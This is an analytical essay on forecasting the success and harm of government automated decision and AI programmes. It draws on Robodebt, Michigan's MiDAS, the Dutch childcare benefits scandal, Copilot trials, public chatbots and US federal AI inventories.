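A government system can open quickly, cost little and still harm thousands of people by making wrong decisions about them. Australia's Robodebt started as a pilot within months of cabinet approval and then expanded, so it would probably count as a success in a database of cost and schedule overruns. Most of its cost came later, in refunds, legal fees and compensation. Michigan's unemployment agency and the Dutch tax authority did similar damage. In all three cases, the government was trying to recover benefits it had supposedly overpaid.

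### Robodebt

Australians on benefits report their earnings every fortnight, and each payment depends on that fortnight's earnings. The tax office holds their income for the whole year. Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Department of Human Services automatically compared the two. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) sets out the steps. The system divided a person's yearly employment income evenly across the fortnights and treated anything above the reported amount as undeclared earnings. The person then had to prove otherwise, and if they couldn't, the department demanded repayment.

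The error came from averaging annual income across the whole year. Suppose someone earns A$26,000 from July to December, loses the job, and claims benefits from January to June while truthfully reporting no income. Averaged over 26 fortnights, that income is A$1,000 a fortnight, so the person appears to have hidden A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. According to Justice Murphy in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), many people on benefits have casual or intermittent work, and senior officials and ministers should have seen the problem.

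In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services also advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that cabinet approved in March 2015 didn't mention averaging and said no new legislation was needed, according to the Royal Commission report quoted by Justice Beach in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues who were preparing that proposal, and that another had misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared four other people of corrupt conduct. In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the system complied with the law, and the system ran for another two and a half years.

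Tribunals repeatedly rejected averaging as proof of a debt, but the department kept using it. It stopped only after people challenged their debts in the Federal Court and the Solicitor-General advised, in September 2019, that parts of the process were unlawful. By then the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The Royal Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after being caught up in the scheme.

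In 2015 the Australian government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years from a package of measures, mostly from Robodebt. AAP's *Robodebt royal commission report to be handed down* gives a target of A$4.7 billion, probably because later budgets raised it. The Royal Commission estimated that the scheme saved A$406 million and cost A$971 million, a net loss of A$565 million. The prime minister read out these estimates in Shorten's *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*.

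Those estimates date from 2023. In June 2026 Beach approved a further settlement of up to A$548.5 million, on top of the A$112 million settlement the court approved in 2021. The new settlement could bring the net loss to about A$1.1 billion. It was possible because the Royal Commission had published thousands of documents about what officials knew. The last payments are due in July 2028, 13 years after the scheme began.

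The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026) gives a higher figure of more than A$2.4 billion, which almost exactly equals the sum of the unlawful debts and the two settlements. If that is how the newspaper calculated it, the total includes about A$1 billion of debt that the government never collected and another A$751 million that it collected and had to return. The A$1.1 billion is the better figure to compare with the promised savings.

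### MiDAS

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency made a similar mistake. From October 2013 to August 2015 it used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to find fraud and set penalties. People claim unemployment benefit week by week, but the agency often had only their total wages for a quarter, which it averaged across the whole quarter. Someone who had worked in April and claimed benefits in June could therefore appear to have hidden a job. Because of a fault in importing data, the $47 million system also often made fraud findings from incomplete information, according to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*.

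The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) describes what happened to Grant Bauserman. In December 2014 the agency told him that he had misled it and owed $19,910. He appealed on its website, but six months later it took his tax refund. It didn't accept that he had done nothing wrong until September 2015. Another claimant, Teddy Broe, said he hadn't received the agency's first messages, and his bill grew to more than $8,000.

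The agency later reviewed about 50,000 cases involving some 40,000 people, according to the Unemployment Insurance Agency (2017). The results differed greatly depending on whether staff had been involved:

- The computer alone had decided about 22,000 cases. The state's first review found that 93% of the fraud findings it checked were wrong, as Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported.
- Staff had had some part in about 28,000 others. By May 2017 the agency had reviewed 14,454 of these and reversed 47.5%. In 72% of the reversals, the cause was averaged wages.

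If both rates held for the remaining cases, about two thirds of all the fraud findings were wrong. The error rate was much lower where staff were involved, though the two groups may have differed in other ways. Still, nearly half of the findings that staff had handled were overturned on review. A promise to keep "a human in the loop" is therefore weak reassurance unless the staff have the time and information to disagree.

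Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) gives a similar error rate of 92%, based on the agency winning only 8% of appeals. But people who appeal are more likely to be innocent than those who don't, so the state's own review is better evidence.

The agency stopped automatic fraud decisions in August 2015. According to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016), the backlog of appeals had peaked four months earlier at more than 26,000, though it had begun to grow before MiDAS was launched. The US Department of Labor also banned the averaging. The state auditor's critical reports came only in 2016.

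The software itself stayed in use. In a reply to auditors, the Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) described how MiDAS had handled fraud questions on pandemic claims. A forecasting question about whether an agency will "withdraw" a system should therefore specify whether ending its automatic decisions counts as withdrawal.

Refunds were small at first because the agency had never collected many of the penalties. By May 2017 it had repaid $722,093 in the reversed cases that staff had handled. In 2022 the state's Supreme Court ruled that claimants could seek damages, and later that year Michigan agreed to pay $20 million.

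### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority, which also pays childcare benefit, wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters from the mid-2000s until 2019. In 2013 it introduced a risk model that learned from past applications and scored new ones, and officials examined the high-scoring applications. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the model had used whether an applicant was a Dutch national as an indicator, and ruled this discriminatory.

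Officials used the model to choose whom to investigate, but a strict reading of the law determined how much parents owed. Under that reading, parents who couldn't prove they had paid their full share of the childcare costs could lose the whole year's benefit. Some had to repay tens of thousands of euros over a small shortfall or a missing document. The highest administrative court supported this reading until October 2019. Officials also pursued many parents because they had used a childcare agency that was under investigation, so not all the harm can be attributed to the model.

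Parents, their lawyers, journalists and a few persistent MPs forced the authority to stop. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry called the parents' treatment an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned the next month. In early 2020 the state had set aside about €500 million for compensation, but within two years it expected to pay more than €5 billion, partly because it had promised each recognised victim at least €30,000. By 2025 it had recognised roughly 40,000 parents. There is no savings target as clear as Robodebt's to compare with this cost, but the fraud checks seem very unlikely to have recovered anything close to €5 billion.

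### Simple rules and machine learning

Only the Dutch authority used machine learning, and only to select people for checks. Robodebt and MiDAS, which made decisions automatically, were technically simpler than the Dutch system. Robodebt calculated debts with a division and a subtraction, and MiDAS applied rules that people had programmed into it.

These cases are relevant to a forecast about AI because the causes of the harm could recur with any technology. Yearly income data doesn't show which fortnights someone worked, even if a machine learning model processes it. An agency that treats a failure to reply as evidence of guilt will wrong people who moved house and missed its letters, whatever software it uses. AI could remove some errors, for example by extracting fortnightly earnings from payslips, but only if the agency collects the payslips.

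Machine learning adds the risk that a model will learn to treat some groups as suspect without anyone having decided that it should, and the risk that its scores will be hard to explain to the official who has to check them. So a forecaster shouldn't estimate a lower chance of harm just because a new system is more advanced than Robodebt, and has some reason to estimate a higher one if nobody can explain its scores.

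### Sixty-one cancelled systems

Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022) assembled the broadest collection of such cases in *Automating Public Services*. In 2020 they asked researchers and campaigners in several countries for examples of automated decision systems that governments had paused or cancelled, and searched news reports, official documents and websites for more. They found 61 in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand. They studied 12 in detail, including Robodebt and MiDAS, and interviewed 23 people. Their Dutch case is SyRI, a separate fraud detection system that a court found in 2020 to violate human rights.

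More than half of the 61 systems were in policing and justice, and 12 dealt with welfare and benefits. Governments stopped 31 after putting them into use, nine after a pilot and three during development. The other 18 cases were bans or moratoriums, mostly on facial recognition, and many of the agencies they covered may never have used the technology.

Most cancellations had more than one cause.

| Factor in the decision to cancel | Systems |
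|---|---|
| Agency's doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical government review | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Procurement or ownership problems | 6 |

The most common factor was doubt about whether the system worked, so a forecaster should look for evidence of accuracy as well as signs of a coming scandal. The table probably overstates the role of the media and campaigners, because Redden and colleagues found their cases partly by searching news reports and asking campaigners. They were much less likely to count a system that an agency quietly switched off.

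Some of these cancellations were good decisions. The German state of Baden-Württemberg asked outside experts to evaluate a crime-prediction system and then decided not to adopt it. Counting that decision as harm in a forecast would penalise the state for running a proper trial.

### Why 61 failures give no failure rate

To calculate a failure rate, a forecaster has to divide the number of failures by the number of systems that governments ran. Sixty-one cancellations would be about 10% of 600 systems, but only about 1% of 6,000. Redden and colleagues couldn't calculate the rate because most of the governments they studied had no public register of such systems. France was preparing one, and a few cities, including Amsterdam, Helsinki and New York, already had their own.

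The data are better in 2026, but still not good enough to estimate a failure rate. The US federal inventory gives a total number of AI uses, of which agencies have retired about 9%. That share isn't a failure rate, because an agency may retire a tool after a successful trial or replace it with a better one. More than half of the uses in the European Commission's collection haven't got past a pilot, so it is too early to know how they will turn out.

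These lists would also leave out a system as simple as Robodebt because they cover only AI, and this gap matters especially for benefits and tax. The American inventory would leave out MiDAS for the same reason, and also because it covers federal agencies and MiDAS belonged to a state. A register of automated decisions, whatever the technology, would be much more useful for forecasting harm.

The inventories could eventually be used to calculate a rate of harm. Somebody could take the 445 entries that American agencies labelled high-impact in 2025, before most of the outcomes are known, and check in 2030 how many a court had stopped or an agency had withdrawn because of wrong decisions. Until someone does this, any figure for that rate depends on a guess about how many systems there are.

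### A checklist for harm

Robodebt, MiDAS and the Dutch benefits scandal share several features, most of which were visible before the worst of the damage. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. Several of them name documents that a government should have ready before such a system starts, and a forecaster can ask for these.

| Feature | Where it appeared | What to check in a new programme |
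|---|---|---|
| People have to disprove the decision | All three | What happens if someone doesn't reply; whether the agency can collect money during an appeal |
| No human check with time to disagree | Robodebt and MiDAS; Dutch officials did check files, but often didn't know why the model had flagged them | Cases per official per day; how often officials overrule the system |
| The budget already counts the savings | Robodebt; the Dutch fraud teams were also under pressure to recover money | Whether the finance ministry has seen the assumptions and data behind the savings |
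| Officials set legal warnings aside | Robodebt; a Dutch official's 2017 memo advising compensation | Whether the proposal to ministers includes the legal advice |
| The data don't match the decision | Robodebt and MiDAS | Whether the data cover the same period, person and type of income as the legal rule |

A savings target is dangerous mainly because it makes a fault harder to admit. Once a budget includes A$1.7 billion of recovered debts, an official who reports that the debts are unlawful is also reporting a budget shortfall.

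The checklist has the same weakness as the list of 61, because it comes from systems that went wrong and many harmless ones must share some of its features. Tax offices commonly send letters asking people to explain a mismatch, and most of these cause no scandal. Nobody has measured how common the features are among harmless systems, so it is unclear how much they should raise the forecast risk of harm.

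### Turning the checklist into a range

The event to forecast is a failed harm test, meaning that a court or regulator stops the system or the agency withdraws it because of wrong decisions. The five-year limit suggested earlier would have been long enough for Robodebt and MiDAS, but the Dutch authority was still using its risk model after more than five years. Ten years is safer for a system that decides on benefits or tax, although the forecaster then waits longer for the answer.

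Redden and colleagues found 12 cancelled systems in welfare and benefits. If governments in the countries they searched had run between 100 and 1,000 comparable systems, which is a guess, the cancellation rate would be between about 1% and 12%. This gives a starting range for the rate of harm. The true rate could fall outside it, because agencies cancelled some of the 12 for reasons other than harm, and other harmful systems never came to light.

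The forecaster then adjusts for the checklist. Each of the three cases had at least three of the five features, so the forecaster might assume that nearly all harmful systems do. If half of harmless systems also do, finding three or more features in a new programme roughly doubles the odds of harm. If only a fifth do, the odds rise about fivefold.

| Starting probability | Odds doubled | Odds multiplied by five |
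|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 5% |
| 12% | 21% | 41% |

A programme with three or more features would therefore have a chance of serious harm between 2% and about 40%. For a programme with none of them, the chance should be below the starting range, provided the forecaster has seen the documents and isn't relying on the agency's word. Nobody knows enough to give a single figure such as 15%. The range can still support a decision, because even a 2% chance is high for a system that could wrongly demand money from 400,000 people.

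Any forecast of savings should use the same range. Suppose a programme would save €500 million if all went well, but make a net loss of €400 million, after refunds and compensation, if a court stopped it. With a 2% chance of that, the expected saving is €482 million, and with a 40% chance it is €140 million.

The best way to narrow the range is to test the system's decisions before it can issue payment demands. An agency can pick flagged cases at random, have experienced staff decide them again from the full records, and publish how often the two decisions differ. The sample doesn't need to be large. At the error rate that Michigan's first review found, a check of 50 automatic fraud findings would have found about 46 wrong.

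## Results of government AI so far

Most published results for government AI cover how many staff use an AI assistant and how much time they think it saves. Few studies measure the work itself, and hardly any compare the cost with an approved budget. The evidence that AI helps comes mainly from trials of tools for staff, and the clearest evidence of harm comes from the systems that decide benefit and tax cases.

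### The 26 minutes

The most quoted result is still the saving of 26 minutes a day from the British government's trial, between October and December 2024, of Copilot, which is built into programs such as Word and Outlook. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) confirms that the figure was self-reported. Users chose a range, from under five minutes to more than an hour, and the analysts took the midpoint of each range, counting the top one as 60 minutes.

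The 7,115 survey respondents used Copilot more than licence holders in general. Only 2% of them had never used it, whereas about 20% of licence holders were inactive in a typical month. If the inactive staff saved no time, the average saving across all licences would be nearer 21 minutes.

The Department for Business and Trade, one of the 12 organisations in the trial, ran its own evaluation of 1,000 licences, *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). For a week, 300 staff kept a diary of how long each task took with Copilot and how long they estimated it would have taken without it. The evaluators counted the time spent on a task as a loss if the person didn't use Copilot's output or did the task only because they had Copilot.

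| Task | Average hours saved, as reported | After both corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Transcribing or summarising meetings | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Data analysis | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Writing an email | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Generating images | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Scheduling | 0 | −0.6 |

Weighting each task by its number of diary entries gives a saving of almost an hour per person per working day before the corrections and about 24 minutes after them. The corrections may subtract too much, since a meeting summary that nobody would otherwise have written can still be useful. The corrected figure is close to the 26 minutes from the larger trial, but this is weak confirmation because both figures come from self-reports.

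The evaluation also found no robust evidence that the time savings improved productivity. The evaluators wrote that productivity "was not a key aim" and that they had collected little data on it, so this finding doesn't show that Copilot had no effect. They did ask six people without licences, who hadn't noticed any improvement among colleagues who had one.

Australia's government ran a similar trial with several thousand staff in the first half of 2024. Most participants thought Copilot made them faster, but only about a third used it every day. That evaluation, too, relied largely on what staff reported.

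### A comparison group

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs Britain's benefits system, improved on these designs by also surveying staff without Copilot. DWP (2026) compared 1,716 licence holders with 2,535 colleagues of similar grades and business areas. After adjusting for differences between the groups, it estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day (95% confidence interval: 17 to 22 minutes).

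The researchers estimated a separate saving for each of eight routine tasks, from nine minutes for summarising meetings to 26 for finding information, and the headline figure of 19 minutes is the average of the eight. Together the savings would come to more than two and a half hours a day, which isn't plausible. The 19 minutes therefore seems to be a saving per type of task and can't be compared with the 26 minutes a day from the larger trial.

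The estimate also depends heavily on adjusting for how interested people were in AI, without which it was only 10 to 12 minutes. DWP suggests that enthusiasts spend longer on these tasks when they don't have Copilot, so ignoring their enthusiasm understates the saving. But the survey took place months after staff received their licences, and using Copilot may itself have made them more interested. Half of the users recalled being extremely interested in getting a licence, while 77% were extremely interested in keeping it. Adjusting for something the tool may have changed can make an estimate too high or too low. In the department's favour, it chose the full set of adjustments before it collected the data.

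Staff had volunteered or been nominated for licences, nobody measured their work before the trial, and the times were self-reported. All the users worked in central offices, so the results may not apply to Jobcentres. The study is decent evidence that Copilot saved some time in office work, but not of how much time it saved.

It also gives some indication of financial value, since 89% of the users who saved time spent that time on other work. In his letter about the 26 minutes, published by the House of Commons, Clifton-Brown also asked whether the benefits would outweigh the costs of licences, training and cyber security. The trade department left value for money to a separate assessment, and the cross-government trial reported only that 85% of users thought Copilot was good value.

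### What happens when somebody times the work

Experiments on set tasks give stronger evidence of benefit. *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) reports one with public sector staff. On a document task, the group with generative AI finished 34% faster, and human markers scored its answers 17% higher. On a data task, its answers scored 12% lower and it was no faster.

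The trade department found much the same pattern when it observed 11 people working. Those with Copilot summarised reports in about 13 minutes, against 42 for those without, and their summaries were more accurate. In Excel, Copilot users were slower and less accurate. They made slides in 11 minutes, against 19 for the others, but scored 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy, against 5. With so few people, differences in skill could explain any one of these results, but the general pattern is more credible because it matches the larger experiment.

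These studies tested tools from 2025 or earlier, so the poor results on data analysis may no longer hold. The gap between reported and observed time savings is likely to last longer. The trade department's staff reported in their diaries that they saved over half an hour on each data analysis task, even after the corrections, but the observed users took longer than their colleagues.

Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* describes a more specialised assistant, a chatbot that helps caseworkers in the United States answer questions about benefits such as Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes. In a randomised trial, it improved their accuracy by 40% on average, with the largest gains in the hardest cases. According to Nava, the company that developed the chatbot, 125 caseworkers answered hypothetical questions based on real experiences. The researchers showed them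 the AI's answers, so the trial didn't test whether busy caseworkers would open the chatbot themselves. In a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles, use tended to decline.

In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial of generative AI with benefits adjudicators, who decide claims. They found that it may make decisions more consistent between adjudicators, and concluded that AI for legal work needs testing in the setting where people will use it.

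These studies provide evidence mainly about use and benefit. They cannot establish whether programmes meet the tests of cost, date or scope, because they are trials and most had no approved full service to measure against.

| Tool | Use by the intended people | Measured benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot in 12 organisations | About 80% active in a month, but only for three months | Not shown; savings self-reported |
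| Copilot at the trade department | 64% active in a week, but only for three months | Not shown; 11 people observed |
| Copilot at DWP | Most users active daily or weekly during the trial | Partly shown; comparison group, but self-reported times |
| Generative AI on set tasks | Not tested | Shown for documents, not for data |
| Chatbot for caseworkers | Tended to decline over 14 weeks | Shown in an experiment with hypothetical questions |

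The test of use requires regular use a year or more after rollout, so even the best of these trials can't pass it yet. The answer to a forecasting question about "use" could also depend on how use is measured. At the trade department, 64% of licence holders used Copilot in an average week but only about 30% on an average working day, and the average user took just over one action a day.

Wider surveys suggest that staff will try such tools whether or not their employer has a programme. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026) covers 3,362 public sector workers in Britain, the United States, South Africa and the European Union, 68% of whom had used generative AI at work by March 2025. That figure counts anyone who had used it even once, but it still makes it unlikely that a rollout would go completely unused.

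### Chatbots for the public

Government chatbots for the public have a weaker record than AI assistants for officials, partly because members of the public are less able to spot wrong answers.

Canada's tax agency launched a chatbot called Charlie in 2020. In 2025 the country's Auditor General asked it six tax questions, and it answered two correctly. If those questions were a random sample, its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 4% to 78%. But the agency's human staff accurately answered only 17% of the general questions auditors asked them about personal tax. A forecaster judging a chatbot's score therefore needs to know how accurate the existing service is.

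New York City's MyCity chatbot, which opened in October 2023, gave business owners incorrect legal advice. Reporters at The Markup, a news site, found in March 2024 that it told employers they could take a share of workers' tips and told landlords they could refuse tenants who pay with housing vouchers. Both are illegal in the city. The city kept the chatbot online with stronger warnings. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, announced he would shut it down, citing its cost and poor quality.

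MyCity opened to the public, so a forecaster who asked only about launch would have counted it as delivered. Whether it failed the harm test depends on how the test is worded. The definition suggested earlier covers withdrawal because of wrong decisions, but a chatbot only gives advice. For this kind of tool, the forecasting question should also cover wrong answers.

Well-measured successes are hard to find. The British government's website team was more careful than New York. *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) describes the team's plan for a series of controlled experiments, beginning with a chatbot that used OpenAI's technology and the site's own pages. Nearly 70% of users found the answers useful, but the team judged that they weren't accurate enough for an official website, so it kept testing instead of opening the chatbot to everyone. Judged by delivery date,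 this looks like slow progress, but it probably spared the government an episode like New York's.

A randomised trial now under way could provide much better evidence. The Centre for Homelessness Impact is testing a chatbot that gives people housing advice and drafts letters to their landlord or council. The researchers will measure whether it reduces the number of people to whom councils owe legal homelessness duties. Unlike satisfaction scores, this outcome shows whether the chatbot achieves its purpose.

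### Core systems and the audits of autumn 2026

There are still no comparable results for AI built into core systems, but two sets of audits from October 2026 describe the conditions in which such AI would have to work.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October, examines how the US Department of Defense oversees responsible use of AI. The department had reported 378 AI uses by February 2026. GAO found problems with collaboration and staffing in the office responsible, and recommended that it define people's roles and how often they meet. The audit covers oversight, so it doesn't show how many of the 378 uses work.

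Canada's Auditor General published nine reports on 29 October. None was about AI, judging by the summaries in The Canadian Press' *The auditor general just released nine reports* (2026), but two covered the kind of project that AI often depends on. An attempt to modernise government call centres went three times over budget, to C$52 million, after officials told bidders to leave out part of the cost of storing data and didn't correct the error. The border agency's new system for collecting duties works, but it needs dozens of workarounds, which the agency expects to take at least 92,000 hours of staff time a year. A British user who really saved 26 minutes a day would save about 96 hours a year, so the workarounds would cancel the savings of roughly 950 such users.

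### From pilot to wide use in Britain

Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found few British examples of successful large-scale use of AI. Its report, *Use of AI in Government* (2025), cites a National Audit Office survey of 87 public bodies, published in March 2024, in which 37% had deployed AI and 70% were piloting or planning it. The survey is old and doesn't show how many pilots later became services. A body also counts as having deployed AI even if it uses only one small tool.

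The committee mainly blamed old systems and poor data. The technology department estimated that 28% of central government's systems were legacy systems in 2024. Of the 72 that posed the highest risk, 21 still had no funding for repair or replacement, and officials admitted that departments had too often spent money meant for this work on other things. In the survey, 62% of bodies named difficulty getting good data as a barrier to AI, and 70% named difficulty recruiting and keeping people with AI skills.

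These obstacles affect some kinds of AI more than others. The Copilot trial reached 20,000 people within weeks, even though many of their departments ran legacy systems, because the assistant works with documents and emails. A system that scores benefit claims, by contrast, needs the claims data. A forecaster should therefore give old systems and poor data much more weight for AI in casework and core systems than for licensed assistants.

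The department accepted the committee's recommendations and set dates for them, so they provide a small forecasting test. Beyond the Vote lists how those dates had changed by May 2026.

| Promised action | Original date | Date given in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Measure what legacy systems cost | January 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
| Track the money for replacing them | January 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
| Set up a framework for buying AI | January 2026 | September 2026 |
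| Report on digital progress and put digital experts on boards | June 2026 | December 2026 |
| Explain how to close the skills gap | March 2026 | Done in May 2026 |

The due date for the buying framework slipped from about ten months after the committee's March 2025 report to about 18 months after it, an 80% longer wait. The department attributed the delays to finding staff and to reorganisation. The delayed items are documents and procedures, which should be easier to deliver on time than a working system.

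The department counted the skills recommendation as complete once it had sent the committee an update, although the goal is to raise digital staff from 5% of the civil service to 10% by 2030. The committee asked about progress again in June, and Mian (2026), the department's top official, replied in July that a plan for the digital workforce was still to come.

The work on legacy systems has a similar gap. The department told the committee in May that it couldn't produce a ranked list of legacy systems across government from its 2024 data, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Department of Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026). The data were incomplete and out of date, and the severity scores were a poor guide to which systems caused inefficiency.

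The government has closed four of its own AI pilots, Ian Murray, the minister for digital government, told MPs (Global Government Forum, *UK closes AI pilots amid ‘strategic changes’ to prioritise legacy tech overhaul*, 2026). Redbox summarised policy papers, Parlex searched parliamentary debates, Caddy helped Citizens Advice advisers, and Medguard supported pharmacists. The government had launched them in January 2025 as part of a suite called Humphrey. It is still developing Extract, which digitises old planning documents, and Consult, which analyses responses to public consultations.

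Murray's reasons were that the department wanted its engineers to work on more urgent problems, including legacy systems, and that commercial products had overtaken several of the tools. Murray didn't cite poor performance, and in early results from a randomised trial, 80% of Caddy's answers had been good enough to pass to advisers without changes. A good trial result therefore doesn't guarantee that a pilot will continue, especially when an agency can buy something similar. A forecasting question about a pilot should specify whether a switch to a commercial product counts as success, since staff may end up with a better tool even though the project has ended.

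### A rate from the American inventories

The US inventories of federal AI uses are the best available source for estimating how many uses reach operation, but they give only a wide range because many outcomes are still undecided. Of the 3,611 uses in the 2025 inventory, roughly 1,120 were in operation, 325 had been retired, and 2,170 were pilots or had not yet reached deployment.

Excluding the undecided uses, 1,120 of 1,445 were operating, or 78%. The share would be 31% if every undecided use failed and 91% if they all succeeded.

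The previous year's inventory, for 2024, had about 2,130 entries. If these included all 325 retired uses, agencies retired roughly 15% of them in a year.

All of these figures have serious flaws:

- The figures for undecided and retired uses come from separate counts by Brookings and FedScoop, and many entries may not give a stage at all.
- Agencies can delete a failed pilot from the list without ever marking it as retired, which makes the 78% too high.
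- Some retired uses had probably been in operation first, which makes the 78% too low as a measure of how many ever got that far.
- Because of NASA's change in reporting, many "new" entries were probably old uses.

The 2024 and 2025 totals also can't show how many of the 2024 pilots were in operation a year later. At most 1,120 (53%) of the 2,130 uses listed in 2024 could have been operating in 2025, but many of those operating in 2025 may have been new entries, and others may already have been operating in 2024. To find out, somebody would have to match the entries by name or identifier and follow each pilot from year to year.

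Until then, a forecaster who knows nothing else about a listed pilot could start with a roughly 50% chance that it reaches operation, and treat anything from 30% to 80% as reasonable. This estimate doesn't cover whether anyone benefits from the tool, which the inventories don't record.

### The claim that 80% of AI projects fail

The claim that more than 80% of AI projects fail is widely repeated, including by the OECD, which attributes it to RAND, an American research organisation. RAND published the figure in a 2024 report on why AI projects fail, but introduced it with the words "by some estimates" and didn't measure it. For its own research, RAND interviewed 65 data scientists and engineers about why projects fail, which can't produce a failure rate.

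Similar numbers had been circulating for years. In 2018 the research firm Gartner predicted that 85% of AI projects would deliver "erroneous outcomes" through 2022. People often misquote this prediction about errors as a finding that 85% of projects failed. In 2019 the technology site VentureBeat reported that 87% of data science projects never reach production, a figure that came from a conference discussion. None of these sources offers a list of projects that anyone could check, and they don't share a definition of failure.

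If failure means never reaching operation, the American inventory contradicts the claim. About 31% of the listed uses are already in operation, and an 80% failure rate would allow at most 20%. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because agencies may drop many ideas before listing them, and the inventory covers government while most of RAND's interviewees worked in industry. If failure means not producing a measured benefit, the true rate could well be above 80%, because so few agencies measure benefits.

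The 80% figure is therefore no use as a base rate. RAND's interviews still help identify what goes wrong, such as teams misunderstanding the problem they are meant to solve or lacking suitable data. RAND also repeats a claim that AI projects fail twice as often as other IT projects. That claim is no better supported than the 80% figure, so it doesn't justify doubling the cancellation rate of ordinary IT projects to forecast AI projects.

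## How AI differs from earlier IT, and how far to adjust

Nobody has measured whether AI projects fail more or less often than other IT projects, so a forecaster can't apply a single correction for AI. The forecaster can instead start from the reference class for the relevant kind of AI and consider each claimed difference separately. Even a real difference may not change the forecast, because past projects may have had the same problem, so that the base rate already includes it, or officials may have allowed for it in their estimate. If AI halves the cost of writing a pensions system and officials halve the budget, the system is cheaper but just as likely to overrun.

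A convenient way to adjust a probability is to change its odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Doubling the odds raises a 60% chance (3 to 2) to 75% (3 to 1), and cutting them by a third lowers the same 60% to 50% (1 to 1).

### Falling prices and growing bills

Agencies increasingly pay for AI by the token, a fragment of text usually shorter than a word. The best reason to expect low bills comes from *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), a study by Roodman and Bye for the research group Epoch AI. They worked out the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games, and found that it fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025 it cost about 30 cents a question to score 75% on a PhD-level science test, and less than 18 months later a newer model did it for 0.04 cents. The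 fall slows from 75-fold a year when models first reach a score to 4.7-fold a year two years later. The rate also depends on the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates of 24.5-fold a year for one set of maths problems and 3.2-fold for another.

The prices agencies pay will probably fall more slowly. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) combines 21,024 posted prices with benchmark scores to build a price index that holds capability constant. On this index, the price per token fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026 (95% interval roughly 10% to 59%), but it didn't fall at all in the last six months. Existing models' prices fell by only about 7% a year, so most of the gain went to buyers who switched to newer models. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) reports a larger fall of about 70% a year on an online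 marketplace for AI models, but that also came from new models rather than price cuts.

These figures differ partly because Roodman and Bye follow the cheapest model that can pass a fixed test, while Zhu follows the whole range of models on sale. Zhu found no clear fall in the price of a completed task, but had data on too few of the cheapest models to test Epoch AI's figure. A business case that assumes a 13-fold fall also assumes that the agency will always switch to the cheapest adequate model and that its work resembles exam questions.

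Agencies are also likely to use more tokens. Agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, use five to 30 times as many tokens per task as simple chatbot questions, according to a McKinsey report described in *Federal AI Contracts Face Higher Costs as Subsidies End* (Blake, 2026). The table gives the cost of a task after one year, as a multiple of today's cost, for an agency that moves from chatbot questions to agents.

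| Tokens per task | Same model, price down 7% | Newer model, price down 40% | Newer model, price down 13-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times as many | 4.7 | 3.0 | 0.4 |
| 30 times as many | 28 | 18 | 2.3 |

The number of tasks can grow too. Weisberger (2026) reported in *U.S. Army finds out unlimited isn't* that the US Army's technology office offered staff "unlimited" tokens in May 2026, but had run out and restored limits by mid-June. The limits protected the budget but restricted a tool that the Army had been urging people to use. A programme that caps spending to avoid a cost overrun can therefore fall short on use instead.

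A reasonable adjustment is to halve the odds of a cost ratio above 2 if the contract has an enforceable cap, and to double them if charges depend on use and are uncapped. Since 14% of public IT projects cost at least twice their budgets, this gives a probability of about 8% with a cap and 25% with uncapped usage charges. The factors are judgements, because there seem to be no published cost ratios for AI that agencies pay for by the token.

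### Leaving a supplier

An agency can stop paying for a licensed assistant, but an agency halfway through a custom build may have nothing usable until it finishes, which gives it a strong reason to keep spending. The right to cancel therefore makes extreme losses less likely, but it doesn't improve the chance of delivery, since a programme that ends early has still failed to provide the service.

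Cancelling also gets harder once an agency has organised its work around a supplier. In 2023 the NHS in England gave the American firm Palantir a seven-year contract, reportedly worth £330 million, for a platform that brings together data from different NHS bodies. The contract has a break clause in 2027. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee urged the government to use it and either build a replacement or buy one from a British supplier, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Vendor lock-in on public sector data is an "unacceptable point of weakness"* (2026). Either choice would start another large IT project, with the risks such projects usually carry. A forecaster should count a right to cancel in a project's favour only if the agency can take its data with it and has another system to move to.

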